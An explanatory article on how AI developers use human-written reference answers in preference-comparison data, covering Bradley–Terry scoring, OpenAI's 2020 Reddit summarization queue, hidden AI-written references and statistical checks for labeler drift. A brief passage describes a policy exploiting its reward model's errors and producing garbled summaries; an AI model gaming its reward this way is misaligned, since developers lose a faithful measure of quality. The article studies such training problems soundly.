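# Human-written reference answers as anchors in preference comparison data

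## Preference comparisons and the purpose of a human answer among them

A preference comparison is one judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models pay people to make tens of thousands of these judgments, then use the results to train models and to check whether a new model is better than an old one. Usually both answers are model samples, meaning a model generated them. Some developers also include answers that people wrote, known as references. Training can run on model samples alone, but there are several reasons to add references.

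Developers collect preference comparisons because a language model first learns to predict the next word of human text, which leaves it imitating good and bad writers alike. Developers mostly want good answers, as OpenAI explained when it described its 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers collect these judgments.

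### The training loop

In one of the posts that OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man who already does flips off bridges and on his snowboard asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. He mentions at the end that he lives in San Jose. In his own summary, he misspells "gymnast" but includes his wish to do gymnastics, his age and his question. A model's summary starts well enough but then adds "given I live in San Jose CA" to the question, which wrongly presents the city as a reason it might be too late.

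To train on such material, developers begin with a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written answers. They give it the post and sample two or more summaries. A labeler, a person hired to judge comparisons, reads the post and picks the better summary. Some projects have labelers compare more answers at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

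Next the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that labelers would prefer. That score then replaces the labeler's judgment in training the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy summarizes a post, receives a score, and shifts toward summaries that score well. OpenAI repeated this step a million times, far more often than it could have asked a person to judge a summary.

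The reward model only approximates human judgment, though, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. When OpenAI trained a policy too hard for high scores, its summary of the gymnastics post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the rest was worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the supervised baseline. They can also sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the training.

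*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls the frozen copy the "reference policy". Other papers call it the "reference model". Here "reference" always means an answer that a person wrote for a given prompt, not the frozen copy.

Training on preferences is now only part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers use comparisons for qualities that can't be checked this way, like tone, clarity and the choice of what to leave out.

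### From comparisons to scores

Labelers say which answer won. The reward model has to produce a number for each answer on its own, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network's output, so one writes each strength as e raised to a score r that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

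P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the poster's own summary 1.5 and the San Jose summary 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will choose the poster's version 73 percent of the time. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The difference between two scores is the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing.

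Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices labelers actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and developers average it over all comparisons. If the labeler picks the poster's summary in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picks the other one, it is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores toward each other and eventually past. The strength of the pull equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. A result that the model already predicts with 95 percent confidence therefore barely moves it.

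Both formulas use only the difference between scores. If we add 100 to both summaries' scores, making them 101.5 and 100.5, the difference is still 1, the prediction is still 73 percent and the loss is unchanged. No number of comparisons could therefore show which pair of scores is right.

The constant can be different for every prompt, because labelers only compare summaries of the same post. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. In practice a single network scores all the prompts, which discourages large jumps in the constant from one prompt to the next, but the comparison data doesn't rule them out.

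Rafailov and colleagues also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy when training includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In principle, then, training does not need a meaningful zero. The people running it still need one if they want to interpret the scores, because they cannot tell what a score of 2 means without knowing what scores 0.

Something outside the comparisons has to settle that, and a common choice is an average. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores of all the items to sum to zero. This works for a fixed set but badly for a growing one, because the average shifts as items are added. If three models have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth is added that is three points better than the best of them, centering the scores again lowers the old leader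 from 1 to 0, even though its answers have not changed.

The alternative is an anchor, an answer or source of answers that stays fixed while other things change, so that results from different times or models share one scale. Human-written references are natural candidates, since a summary that someone wrote in 2020 will read the same in 2026. Ouyang and colleagues set their reward model's zero at the average score of human-written answers. Saved samples from an old model would stay just as fixed, but with human answers zero means "about as good as what a person wrote", which is easier to explain than "about as good as last year's model".

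Even so, labelers' judgment of a fixed reference text can change. If they come to like terse summaries less, they will judge a terse reference to be worse, which lowers the zero point of the scale.

### Three jobs with different demands

Developers can use a reference in the rating queue, the stream of comparisons they send to labelers, to detect changes in the labelers, measure the models, and supply training pairs for the reward model. None of these uses requires the reference to be the right answer. It is only what one person wrote, and OpenAI warned that the human summaries in its data were not the best that people could produce.

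Similar methods are older than language-model training. The listening-test standard of the telecommunications body ITU (2015) calls for hiding a reference recording and deliberately poor "anchors" among the sounds to be rated. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how exam boards put already-marked answers into examiners' work without telling them. Organizers of translation contests have entered human translations among the machines'.

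Suppose labelers prefer a model's answers to the references 60 percent of the time in March, and its successor's answers 70 percent of the time in June. The successor may be better, or the labelers may have changed their standards, and developers cannot tell which from these rates alone. Lambert lists drift during labeling among the ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. To isolate labeler drift, a gradual change in those standards, developers need a comparison in which neither side can have improved, such as references against samples from one old model. OpenAI's summarization project set out this check. Comparing references with the newest policy's answers would not isolate drift, because the policy changes too. The quality of the two sides hardly matters, provided that labelers do not choose the same one nearly every time.

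When the purpose is to measure the quality of models, a common opponent reduces the number of pairings needed. With 22 models there are 231 possible pairings, but only 22 if each model is compared with a single outside opponent. The opponent's strength, which hardly mattered for the drift check, matters a great deal here. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 22 models as the anchor for ranking the others on 750 prompts, with language models as judges instead of people, and compared each ranking with one built from every possible pairing. With one of the judges, using the mid-strength Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave a rank correlation of 0.957, where 1 would mean the identical order. Using the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, gave 0.818, the lowest of all.

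As the anchor, o3 beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the rivals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted how often two rivals got different verdicts against the same anchor, since only those cases are informative about which rival is better. The share was 45 percent for o3 and 61 percent for the best anchor. They calculate that it takes 617 informative cases to detect that one model beats another in 55 percent of them. That means about 1,000 prompts with the best anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

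All of those anchors were models, and human answers may behave somewhat differently, for example by varying more in quality between prompts. But any opponent that always loses, or always wins, gives every model the same result. Ouyang and colleagues made the same choice on practical grounds four years earlier, when they measured their models against a supervised baseline because it stood "near the middle of the pack".

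**Pairs for training.** Every comparison that includes a reference can also be used to train the reward model, at no extra labeling cost. Evenly matched pairs are less useful for this purpose because labelers often disagree about close calls, which adds a good deal of noise. The labelers who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. It also matters why an answer wins. If labelers prefer the poster's summary of the gymnastics post because it gets his worry right, the reward model may learn something about accuracy. But that summary also contains a misspelling and ends in "?!", and model samples seldom do either. If references usually win and usually have such features, the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding those features. Any feature that reveals who wrote an answer can become a source confound of this kind, and the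 loss formula has no term that separates it from quality.

These demands conflict in practice. A drift check needs a pair that never changes, but a reward model soon gains little from training on the same pair repeatedly. A well-matched opponent stops being well matched once the models improve, and replacing it restores the measurement but breaks the continuity that the drift check depends on. A reference that differs from model samples in some obvious way can serve in a drift check for years, but every training pair that includes it is suspect. Developers who want to use the same human answers for all three purposes have to decide which opponents to pair them with, how often to do so, and which results to use in training the reward model.

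## How human answers are placed in the rating queue

OpenAI's summarization project has one of the best-documented rating queues that include human answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain how they built it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and they published a count of the comparisons by the source of each summary. Readers can use that count to work out how often a reference appeared and what it was compared with.

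### The 2020 summarization queue

People who write a long post on Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". OpenAI used these summaries as the reference answers, so it didn't need to hire writers. The team started from a public collection of about 3 million posts and kept 123,169. It removed duplicates, forums that an outsider would struggle to follow, and posts whose titles began with words like "Update", which usually follow up on something earlier. It also removed any summary shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, where a token is a word or part of one. Over half of the remaining posts came from a single forum about relationships.

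For each post, the team gathered summaries from several sources, including the post's author, the supervised baseline and the current policy, and sent them to labelers in pairs. The team collected labels in large batches and, between batches, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

OpenAI hired labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies. It paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. They first went through paid training, in which some comparisons included the researchers' choice and the reason for it. After training, labelers read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. They then compared the summaries on a 9-point scale that ran from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

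The reward model's training loss used only the labeler's choice and ignored the degree of confidence. The team used the confidence scale to choose among several trained reward models. For each labeler, it estimated the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' judgment 80 percent of the time, and it tested the reward models only on labels above that level.

Most pairs got a single label because the team preferred comparing more pairs to collecting more labels per pair. To monitor individual labelers, the team drew about 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool that others also answered. The shared questions show when one labeler disagrees with the rest, but they would miss a shift that all the labelers made together. To catch that kind of shift, the project kept comparing references with its supervised baseline from batch to batch.

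### How often a reference appeared

The team trained its reward models on four successive datasets, each of which added new labels to the one before. Adding up the published counts gives these shares:

| Dataset | Comparisons | With a reference | Share of dataset | Share of newly added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 5,404 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 41,914 | 21,033 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 47,145 | 23,689 | 50% | 51% |
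| Fourth | 64,709 | 28,242 | 44% | 26% |

About half of the early comparisons involved a reference because, for roughly every comparison between a reference and a baseline sample, Stiennon and colleagues collected another between two samples from that same baseline. In the last round, only about a quarter of the new labels involved a reference, and nearly half (8,665 of 17,564) compared two summaries from the same policy, which had been trained with reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model. The team had no systematic plan for the mix and chose what seemed best at the time. The change makes sense if the next reward model had to distinguish good summaries from slightly better ones in the output of such policies.

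References were mostly compared with answers from weak models. About 76 percent of their 28,242 comparisons were against supervised baselines, usually one of the two earliest. Another 16 percent were against the best of several baseline samples, as picked by a reward model. Only 2,288, or 8 percent, were against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of model the project had set out to build. A dataset with a large share of references can therefore still contain little information about how the current model compares with people.

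People also found some of these pairs easier to judge than others. Two researchers agreed about 80 percent of the time when comparing a reference with a baseline sample, but only about 65 percent of the time when comparing two samples from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning. Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time. The model samples in both comparisons were "high-temperature", meaning that the model chose its words less predictably than usual.

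If two judges are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, a fall in agreement from 80 percent on the easy pairs to 65 percent on the hard ones means that a single label is wrong about twice as often. If each judge picks the better summary with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 80 percent then implies that p is about 0.89, and agreement of 65 percent implies about 0.77. A single label would therefore be wrong about 11 percent of the time on the easy pairs and 23 percent on the hard ones.

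A likely explanation is that a high-temperature baseline sample often contains an obvious mistake, while two samples from one well-trained policy resemble each other. Reference pairs therefore gave OpenAI cleaner labels, but the distinctions they captured mattered less as the policies improved. Asking more people to label the hard pairs helps but costs more. Where the team had enough shared comparisons, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Attempts to discard doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

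### Where references come from

Reddit posters weren't competing with a model when they summarized their own posts, and their summaries are sometimes misleading. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with someone he met at a festival. He explains that he had a girlfriend for three years but they never actually dated. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which makes him sound newly single. A policy trained on preferences got this right and also mentioned the cycling. Posters know their own stories too well to notice what a stranger will misread. Still, their summaries are free, exist in enormous numbers, and are based on the same text that the model is given.

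News highlights are also free, but they fail on that last point. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with bullet-point highlights from the two news sites, which researchers commonly used as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7. The highlights averaged 5.54, while copies of each article's first three sentences averaged 6.23. Length explains part of the difference, because the copied sentences were about 50 percent longer and so covered more. After a correction for length, they still scored slightly higher than the highlights, at 5.68.

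To check whether the labelers had made a mistake, the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 cases themselves. Labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points above the highlights in 20 cases, and had favored the highlights by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 lower-rated highlights, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the editors had written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten added information that isn't in the article, which labelers reasonably assumed was made up. At least three had both faults.

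The labelers were right that the references were bad. Researchers were using highlights that editors had written for another purpose. Copying the top of the article would be enough to beat such a reference, so beating one means little. This was the main reason the project trained on Reddit posts.

For most chatbot requests, no ready-made human answer exists, so Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers write demonstrations, which respond to the actual prompt under instructions that the developer controls. This avoids the highlights problem, but it is slow. Stiennon and colleagues called it prohibitively expensive to spend as much labeler time on good demonstrations as they had spent on comparisons. The quality of the references is also limited by the labelers' knowledge of each subject. And if the people who write the references also judge the answers, they may prefer their own way of writing.

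Developers can hire freelance writers for better prose, or professionals for legal briefs or engineering plans, as in the workplace comparisons of 2025 and 2026. Professional answers can each take an expert hours to write, so there are far fewer of them, and a developer can't easily commission a new set every few months.

### Length, format and hidden authorship

Longer summaries usually cover more of the post, and labelers reward coverage. The 24-to-48-token filter was meant to keep length from deciding the comparison. The trained policies tended to write near the upper limit, and without the filter too few references would have been long enough to compare with them. The filter also raised the average quality of the human references. The reward model rated the summaries it removed worse by more than 0.5 in log-odds on average, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of those it kept. The human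 references in this dataset are therefore somewhat better than the usual Reddit poster's summary. Even within the 24-to-48-token range, the policies wrote longer summaries than people did, and the team had to correct for length afterwards.

Incidental differences in format can also distort a comparison. In the news experiments, the models tokenized text differently, so their outputs differed in capitalization and punctuation. The team converted all the outputs to lower case and then restored the capitals by rule. It also told labelers to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the highlights were originally bullet points.

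Labelers shouldn't know which answer is human, since they might rate it higher or lower for that reason alone. The author's name is easy to leave off, and human readers often can't tell whether a person wrote the answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, cites research in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting machine-written text.

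Models are much better at telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested ten models on 36,427 documents, of which 11,689 were fully human, 16,149 were fully AI-written, and most of the rest had human ideas in AI prose. A reward model is usually smaller than a frontier model, but it also starts out as a language model. Blinding the labelers keeps their opinions of AI out of the labels, but it does not stop a reward model from detecting which answers humans wrote.

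### Photographs among generated images

Developers of image generators have built similar queues, with photographs as the references. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) includes 28,272 photographs in a collection of about 434,000 images. The photographs came from COCO Captions, which pairs pictures with one-sentence descriptions, and these descriptions served as prompts for the generators. In the training portion, a labeler ranked four images for each prompt, which gives six comparisons. When one of the four is a photograph, it takes part in three of them. The training portion has 28,172 prompts with a photograph, so photographs appear in about 84,500 of its 645,090 comparisons, or 13 percent, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's queue.

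Wu and colleagues also did more to hide the source. In their guidelines, they told labelers that the images came "from different AI models" and didn't mention photographs, so labelers had no reason to look for the real one.

The project's agreement figures help explain why OpenAI's reference pairs were easy. Labelers agreed 90 percent of the time when comparing a photograph with an image from GLIDE, the weakest generator for most kinds of image on the project's own benchmark. They agreed 66 percent of the time when the other image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0, one of the best generators at the time, which is about the same as when they compared images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. So comparisons are easy because of a large gap in quality, not because one image is a real photograph, and that gap shrinks as generators improve.

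In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) considered those photographs too poor to mark the upper end of the quality scale. They collected about 5 million images from the internet, scored them with a model trained to predict how attractive people find a picture, and kept 57,759 of the best, spread over 12 categories. Another model then wrote a description of each photograph, and the generators made images from it. These images had the same proportions as the photograph, so that shape wouldn't influence the choice. Between 9 and 19 labelers judged each pair, whereas OpenAI had usually used one.

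In both collections, the prompt describes a photograph that already existed. This gives the reference an advantage that Reddit authors did not have, because a photograph is almost certain to fit its own description.

Even so, people sometimes prefer a model's output to a real photograph. *RefReward-SR* (2026) deals with models that sharpen low-resolution pictures, where the original photograph counts as the correct answer. It reports that people preferred the output of the most advanced models to the original in over 10 percent of comparisons. This is a problem for the method proposed in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), which trains image generators by contrasting real images with generated or altered ones, without collecting human judgments of each pair. The method is reasonable while people nearly always prefer the photographs, but it gets riskier as generators improve. Having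 people judge each pair costs more, but it shows when they prefer the model's output to the reference.

### When a model wrote the "human" answer

All of this assumes that a person wrote the reference. That is a safe assumption for OpenAI's Reddit summaries, because the project ended two years before ChatGPT came out, but it is less safe for references that developers commission now.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They recorded workers' keystrokes and ran the answers through a classifier for machine-written text. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The task was very similar to writing reference answers, since workers were paid to condense a text.

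Forbidding workers to use language models only partly helps. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, as many as 24 percent of workers used one after the researchers had explicitly asked them not to. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) is the source for that figure and also reports that one laboratory saw evidently AI-mediated answers in up to 45 percent of its submissions. Some included lines such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

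By 2025, the rate of suspected AI use depended heavily on where participants were hired. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged under 10 percent of participants for AI use on Prolific, which specializes in research studies, and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, politely asking participants to avoid AI reduced detected use to zero. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell.

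*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a keystroke study of 928 people on Prolific, found that about 9 percent had outsourced their answers despite measures to deter them. Those participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who keeps the writers with the best-looking work could therefore unintentionally favor those who use AI.

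The newest figures are lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used chat histories to identify AI use, rather than guessing from style or typing. They matched histories shared by 408 Prolific workers, all regular ChatGPT users, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 percent of the submissions, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one.

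That 1 percent is probably too low for reference writing. It covers research tasks of every kind, many of which involve no writing, and it leaves out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. Sehgal and colleagues found that help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and reference writing is usually both. They also found that 5 percent of the workers made 64 percent of the assisted submissions, so if a few dozen people write a developer's references, one or two heavy users could supply a good part of the set. Those users would risk little, since the workers in the study were paid for 99.6 percent of their assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI.

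None of these studies observed people writing references for an AI developer, which may supervise its writers more closely than an academic survey does. But people who collect text for research have trouble keeping machine writing out. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones. These 44 mostly relied on the style of the text or suspiciously fast completion to spot them, and about one in seven left the answers in the data with no special treatment.

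Collecting references from the web instead, as OpenAI did with Reddit, no longer avoids the problem. The Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. 35 percent of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed significant signs of AI writing, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

Human references are a less stable anchor when some are secretly AI-written, because that share can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a model beats truly human references 70 percent of the time and AI-written ones 50 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the references are AI-written, the measured win rate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 percent. If the developer commissions a new set a year later and the AI-written share has risen to 60 percent, the same model scores 58 percent. More of the "human"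 references now come from another company's model, and those references will improve whenever the writers' chatbots do.

If nobody adds to a reference set, its AI-written share stays the same, so it can still be used to compare results over time. But if some of it is AI-written, a score of zero no longer accurately means "as good as a person". Developers who need new references can record keystrokes as people write, or have a frontier model screen the finished texts. They can also use answers from before late 2022, which are almost certainly human, but today's models may have been trained on them.

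## Detecting labeler drift with a fixed pair

Stiennon and colleagues had reason to expect that their labelers' standards would change. They gave labelers a list of six qualities of a good summary, starting with how well it captures the essence of the post, and told them to give more weight to those near the top. Labelers would learn the exact trade-offs "through practice and feedback".

In one hard case, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One model summary mentions the dresses and her worries about the bridal party but claims that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other says only that she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first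 summary and three chose the second. If labelers became slightly stricter about accuracy, the majority would flip even though neither summary had changed.

### The 2020 check

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues note that standards might drift as new labelers join and existing ones gain practice. Labelers might then agree with the researchers less often, or some policies might seem to become more or less popular. To guard against this, the team had labelers compare supervised-baseline samples with references in most batches and tracked how often they preferred each. Two unchanging sources compared repeatedly like this are a fixed pair. The team reports that the preference rate stayed relatively constant, within noise.

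The paper doesn't report the rate for each batch or the number of pairs behind it, so readers can't tell how large a shift the team would have noticed. The published counts of training comparisons also raise doubts about how fixed the pair was. The project trained several generations of supervised baselines and compared references with each one in only one round of data collection. All the comparisons with the first baseline were collected for the first dataset, all 12,779 with the second baseline were added in the second, and neither count grew later.

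The team's pair was fixed within a round but not across the whole project, unless the team kept some check comparisons out of the training data. A better baseline in the next round would raise the rate just as a change in the labelers would, and stricter labelers could hide the improvement. The reported stability is therefore better evidence against drift within a round than across the whole project.

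### How small a shift the check can detect

Suppose labelers prefer the baseline to the reference in 43 percent of 400 pairs. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.43 × 0.57/400) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The next batch has its own chance error, so the difference between the two batches has a standard error of about 3.5 points. They would have to differ by about 7 points to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. If the true rate moved by 5 points, this test would catch it only about 30 percent of the time.

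To catch a shift of size d with 80 percent probability, each batch needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

pairs, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent detection rate. For a 5-point shift this gives about 1,540 pairs per batch. A 2-point shift takes about 9,600. Developers can halve these numbers by comparing each new batch with the average of many earlier ones, which has little chance error of its own.

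These formulas assume independent judgments, but some labelers consistently lean toward one source. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply a correction from survey statistics to raters who share working conditions, and it also works for judgments that share a labeler. It divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If 20 labelers judge 20 pairs each and ρ is 0.05, the 400 judgments count as only about 205 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points. Keeping the same labelers from batch to batch removes most of this problem, because their leanings affect both batches equally.

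Testing after every batch makes false alarms more likely. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate per test, 20 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Factories have long dealt with this with control charts, which usually set the alarm limits three standard errors from the normal level. Here the limits would be 35.6 and 50.4 percent. These limits make false alarms rare, but a slow drift can stay inside them for a long time.

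A cumulative sum catches slow drift sooner by adding up small deviations. If x is the latest percentage, each batch updates the sum as follows:

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − 43 − 1.25).

Subtracting 1.25, half a standard error, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. With the alarm set at 12 and a second sum to detect falls, this method gives a false alarm roughly once in 400 batches, about the same rate as the control chart. In the invented data below, labelers' standards shift after batch 4.

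| Batch of 400 pairs | Labelers preferring the baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 43% | 0 |
| 4 | 41% | 0 |
| 5 | 46% | 1.75 |
| 6 | 48% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 46% | 7.25 |
| 8 | 47% | 10 |
| 9 | 49% | 14.75 (alarm) |

Every batch stays inside the control limits, and neighboring batches always differ by less than 7 points. The cumulative sum still passes 12 in batch 9, five batches after the shift began.

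### Changes that look like drift

An alarm shows that the preference rate has probably moved, but things other than a change in people's standards can move it, such as hiring. Suppose experienced labelers prefer the baseline 43 percent of the time and new ones 53 percent. If newcomers do 40 percent of the work in the next batch, the overall rate rises to 47 percent, although nobody's standards have changed. Developers can check for this by calculating the rate only for labelers who worked on both batches. The shift still matters for the data, but the remedy is to train the newcomers.

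A different mix of prompts can also change the baseline's win rate, even if labelers' standards stay the same. If the baseline wins 50 percent of comparisons on relationship posts and 30 percent on all others, raising the share of relationship posts from 65 to 80 percent moves the overall rate from 43 to 46 percent. Reusing the same pairs would rule this out, but labelers may then recognize them and repeat their earlier choices, which hides real drift. It is safer to set aside a large pool of prompts at the start, save one baseline sample for each, and draw a fresh random set for every batch. Saving the samples also prevents accidental changes to the baseline, such as a different temperature setting. If developers do reuse some pairs, they can compare the win rate on those with the rate on fresh ones to see whether recognition affects the results.

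New instructions are meant to change labelers' standards, so a shift after they are introduced is expected, but it still means the new labels can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To measure the shift, developers can randomly assign half the labelers to use the old instructions for one more batch. Everything else is the same for both halves, so the difference between their labels measures the effect of the new wording. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would likewise treat apparent drift as weaker evidence that the raters changed if it disappears after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the rubric.

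### Correcting other results

Testing companies face the same problem when they reuse an essay question, because the new raters may be stricter or more lenient than the old ones. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes a common solution called trend scoring, in which the new raters also score a set of answers from the first occasion. Those answers haven't changed, so a systematic difference in their scores points to the raters. Li and Brown (2013) used this method in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* to check whether raters of an English test kept the same standards from one administration to another.

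Researchers can also use rescored answers to correct the new scores. *Rater Comparability Scoring and Equating* explains how these answers can serve as an anchor for equating, the statistical adjustment that puts scores from two administrations on one scale. In the simplest case, if the new raters give the old essays half a point less than the original raters did, researchers add half a point to every new essay's score. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that a rescored anchor led to about as much error as equating through equivalent groups of test-takers.

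Some designs take equal numbers of old answers from each score level, which gives rare scores more influence than they have in the real exam. Reweighting corrects the average, but Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) warn in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual significance tests may still be wrong. A developer who fills a fixed pair with unusually hard prompts would have the same problem.

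Preference rates can be corrected in a similar way using log-odds. Suppose the fixed pair moves from 43 to 48 percent, a shift of 0.20 in log-odds toward the baseline, while win rates rise from 60 percent in March to 70 percent in June, as in the earlier example. The June win rate has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.65, or about 66 percent. By this estimate, labeler drift accounts for 4 of the 10 points.

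With only 400 fixed pairs in each batch, however, the shift is very uncertain. Its 95 percent range runs from −0.08 to 0.48, so the corrected win rate could lie anywhere from 59 to 72 percent, before counting the sampling error in the original 70 percent. A correction based on so few pairs can easily add more error than it removes. Developers should use one only when they have enough fixed pairs to measure the shift well, and they should publish the uncorrected figure beside it.

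The correction also assumes that the shift affects the other comparisons as much as the fixed pair. Exam marking gives some reason to doubt this. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the testing company Measurement Inc., summarizes a 2019 journal article in which essay scoring became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient over time, depending on the trait. The effect on students' final scores was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But adding half a point to every trait would have made some of the scores less accurate.

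If a correction seems too risky, developers can try to prevent the drift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the 'GRE'® General Test* (2019) describes how essay raters for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, work through calibration sets that show whether they have understood the scoring rules. The testing company can then retrain raters before they affect many scores.

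### What the fixed pair cannot detect

Suppose labelers judge an answer by adding up its qualities, such as accuracy and coverage, each multiplied by a weight. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B are then the sum, over all qualities, of

weight × (amount in A − amount in B).

If labelers give more weight to accuracy, the log-odds of preferring one answer over another change in proportion to the difference in accuracy between them. The log-odds for a fixed pair don't change if its two answers are equally accurate. If another comparison involves a larger difference in accuracy than the fixed pair, its log-odds shift more, so a uniform correction based on the fixed pair will be too small for it.

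Suppose the references and baseline samples in a fixed pair each contain an invented fact 20 percent of the time and are otherwise evenly matched. A new policy is just as good in other respects but invents a fact only 5 percent of the time. At first, an invented fact lowers a summary's log-odds of being preferred by 0.5. Then labelers get stricter, and it lowers them by 2.

In the fixed pair, the baseline's win rate stays at exactly 50 percent, because invented facts appear only in the baseline's answer as often as they appear only in the reference. Meanwhile, the new policy's win rate against the references rises from 52 to 56 percent, although the policy hasn't changed. The drift check misses this rise, and a correction based on the check would leave the extra 4 points in place.

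Developers can reduce this blind spot by adding pairs that differ in one known way, such as a reference and a copy with one fact changed. Organizers of translation contests have long used damaged translations to check their raters. They replace some of the words in a translation, mix it in with the normal items, and discard the work of raters who don't reliably score it lower than the intact version. A developer who used the same kind of damage in every batch could also see whether labelers were becoming stricter about that fault.

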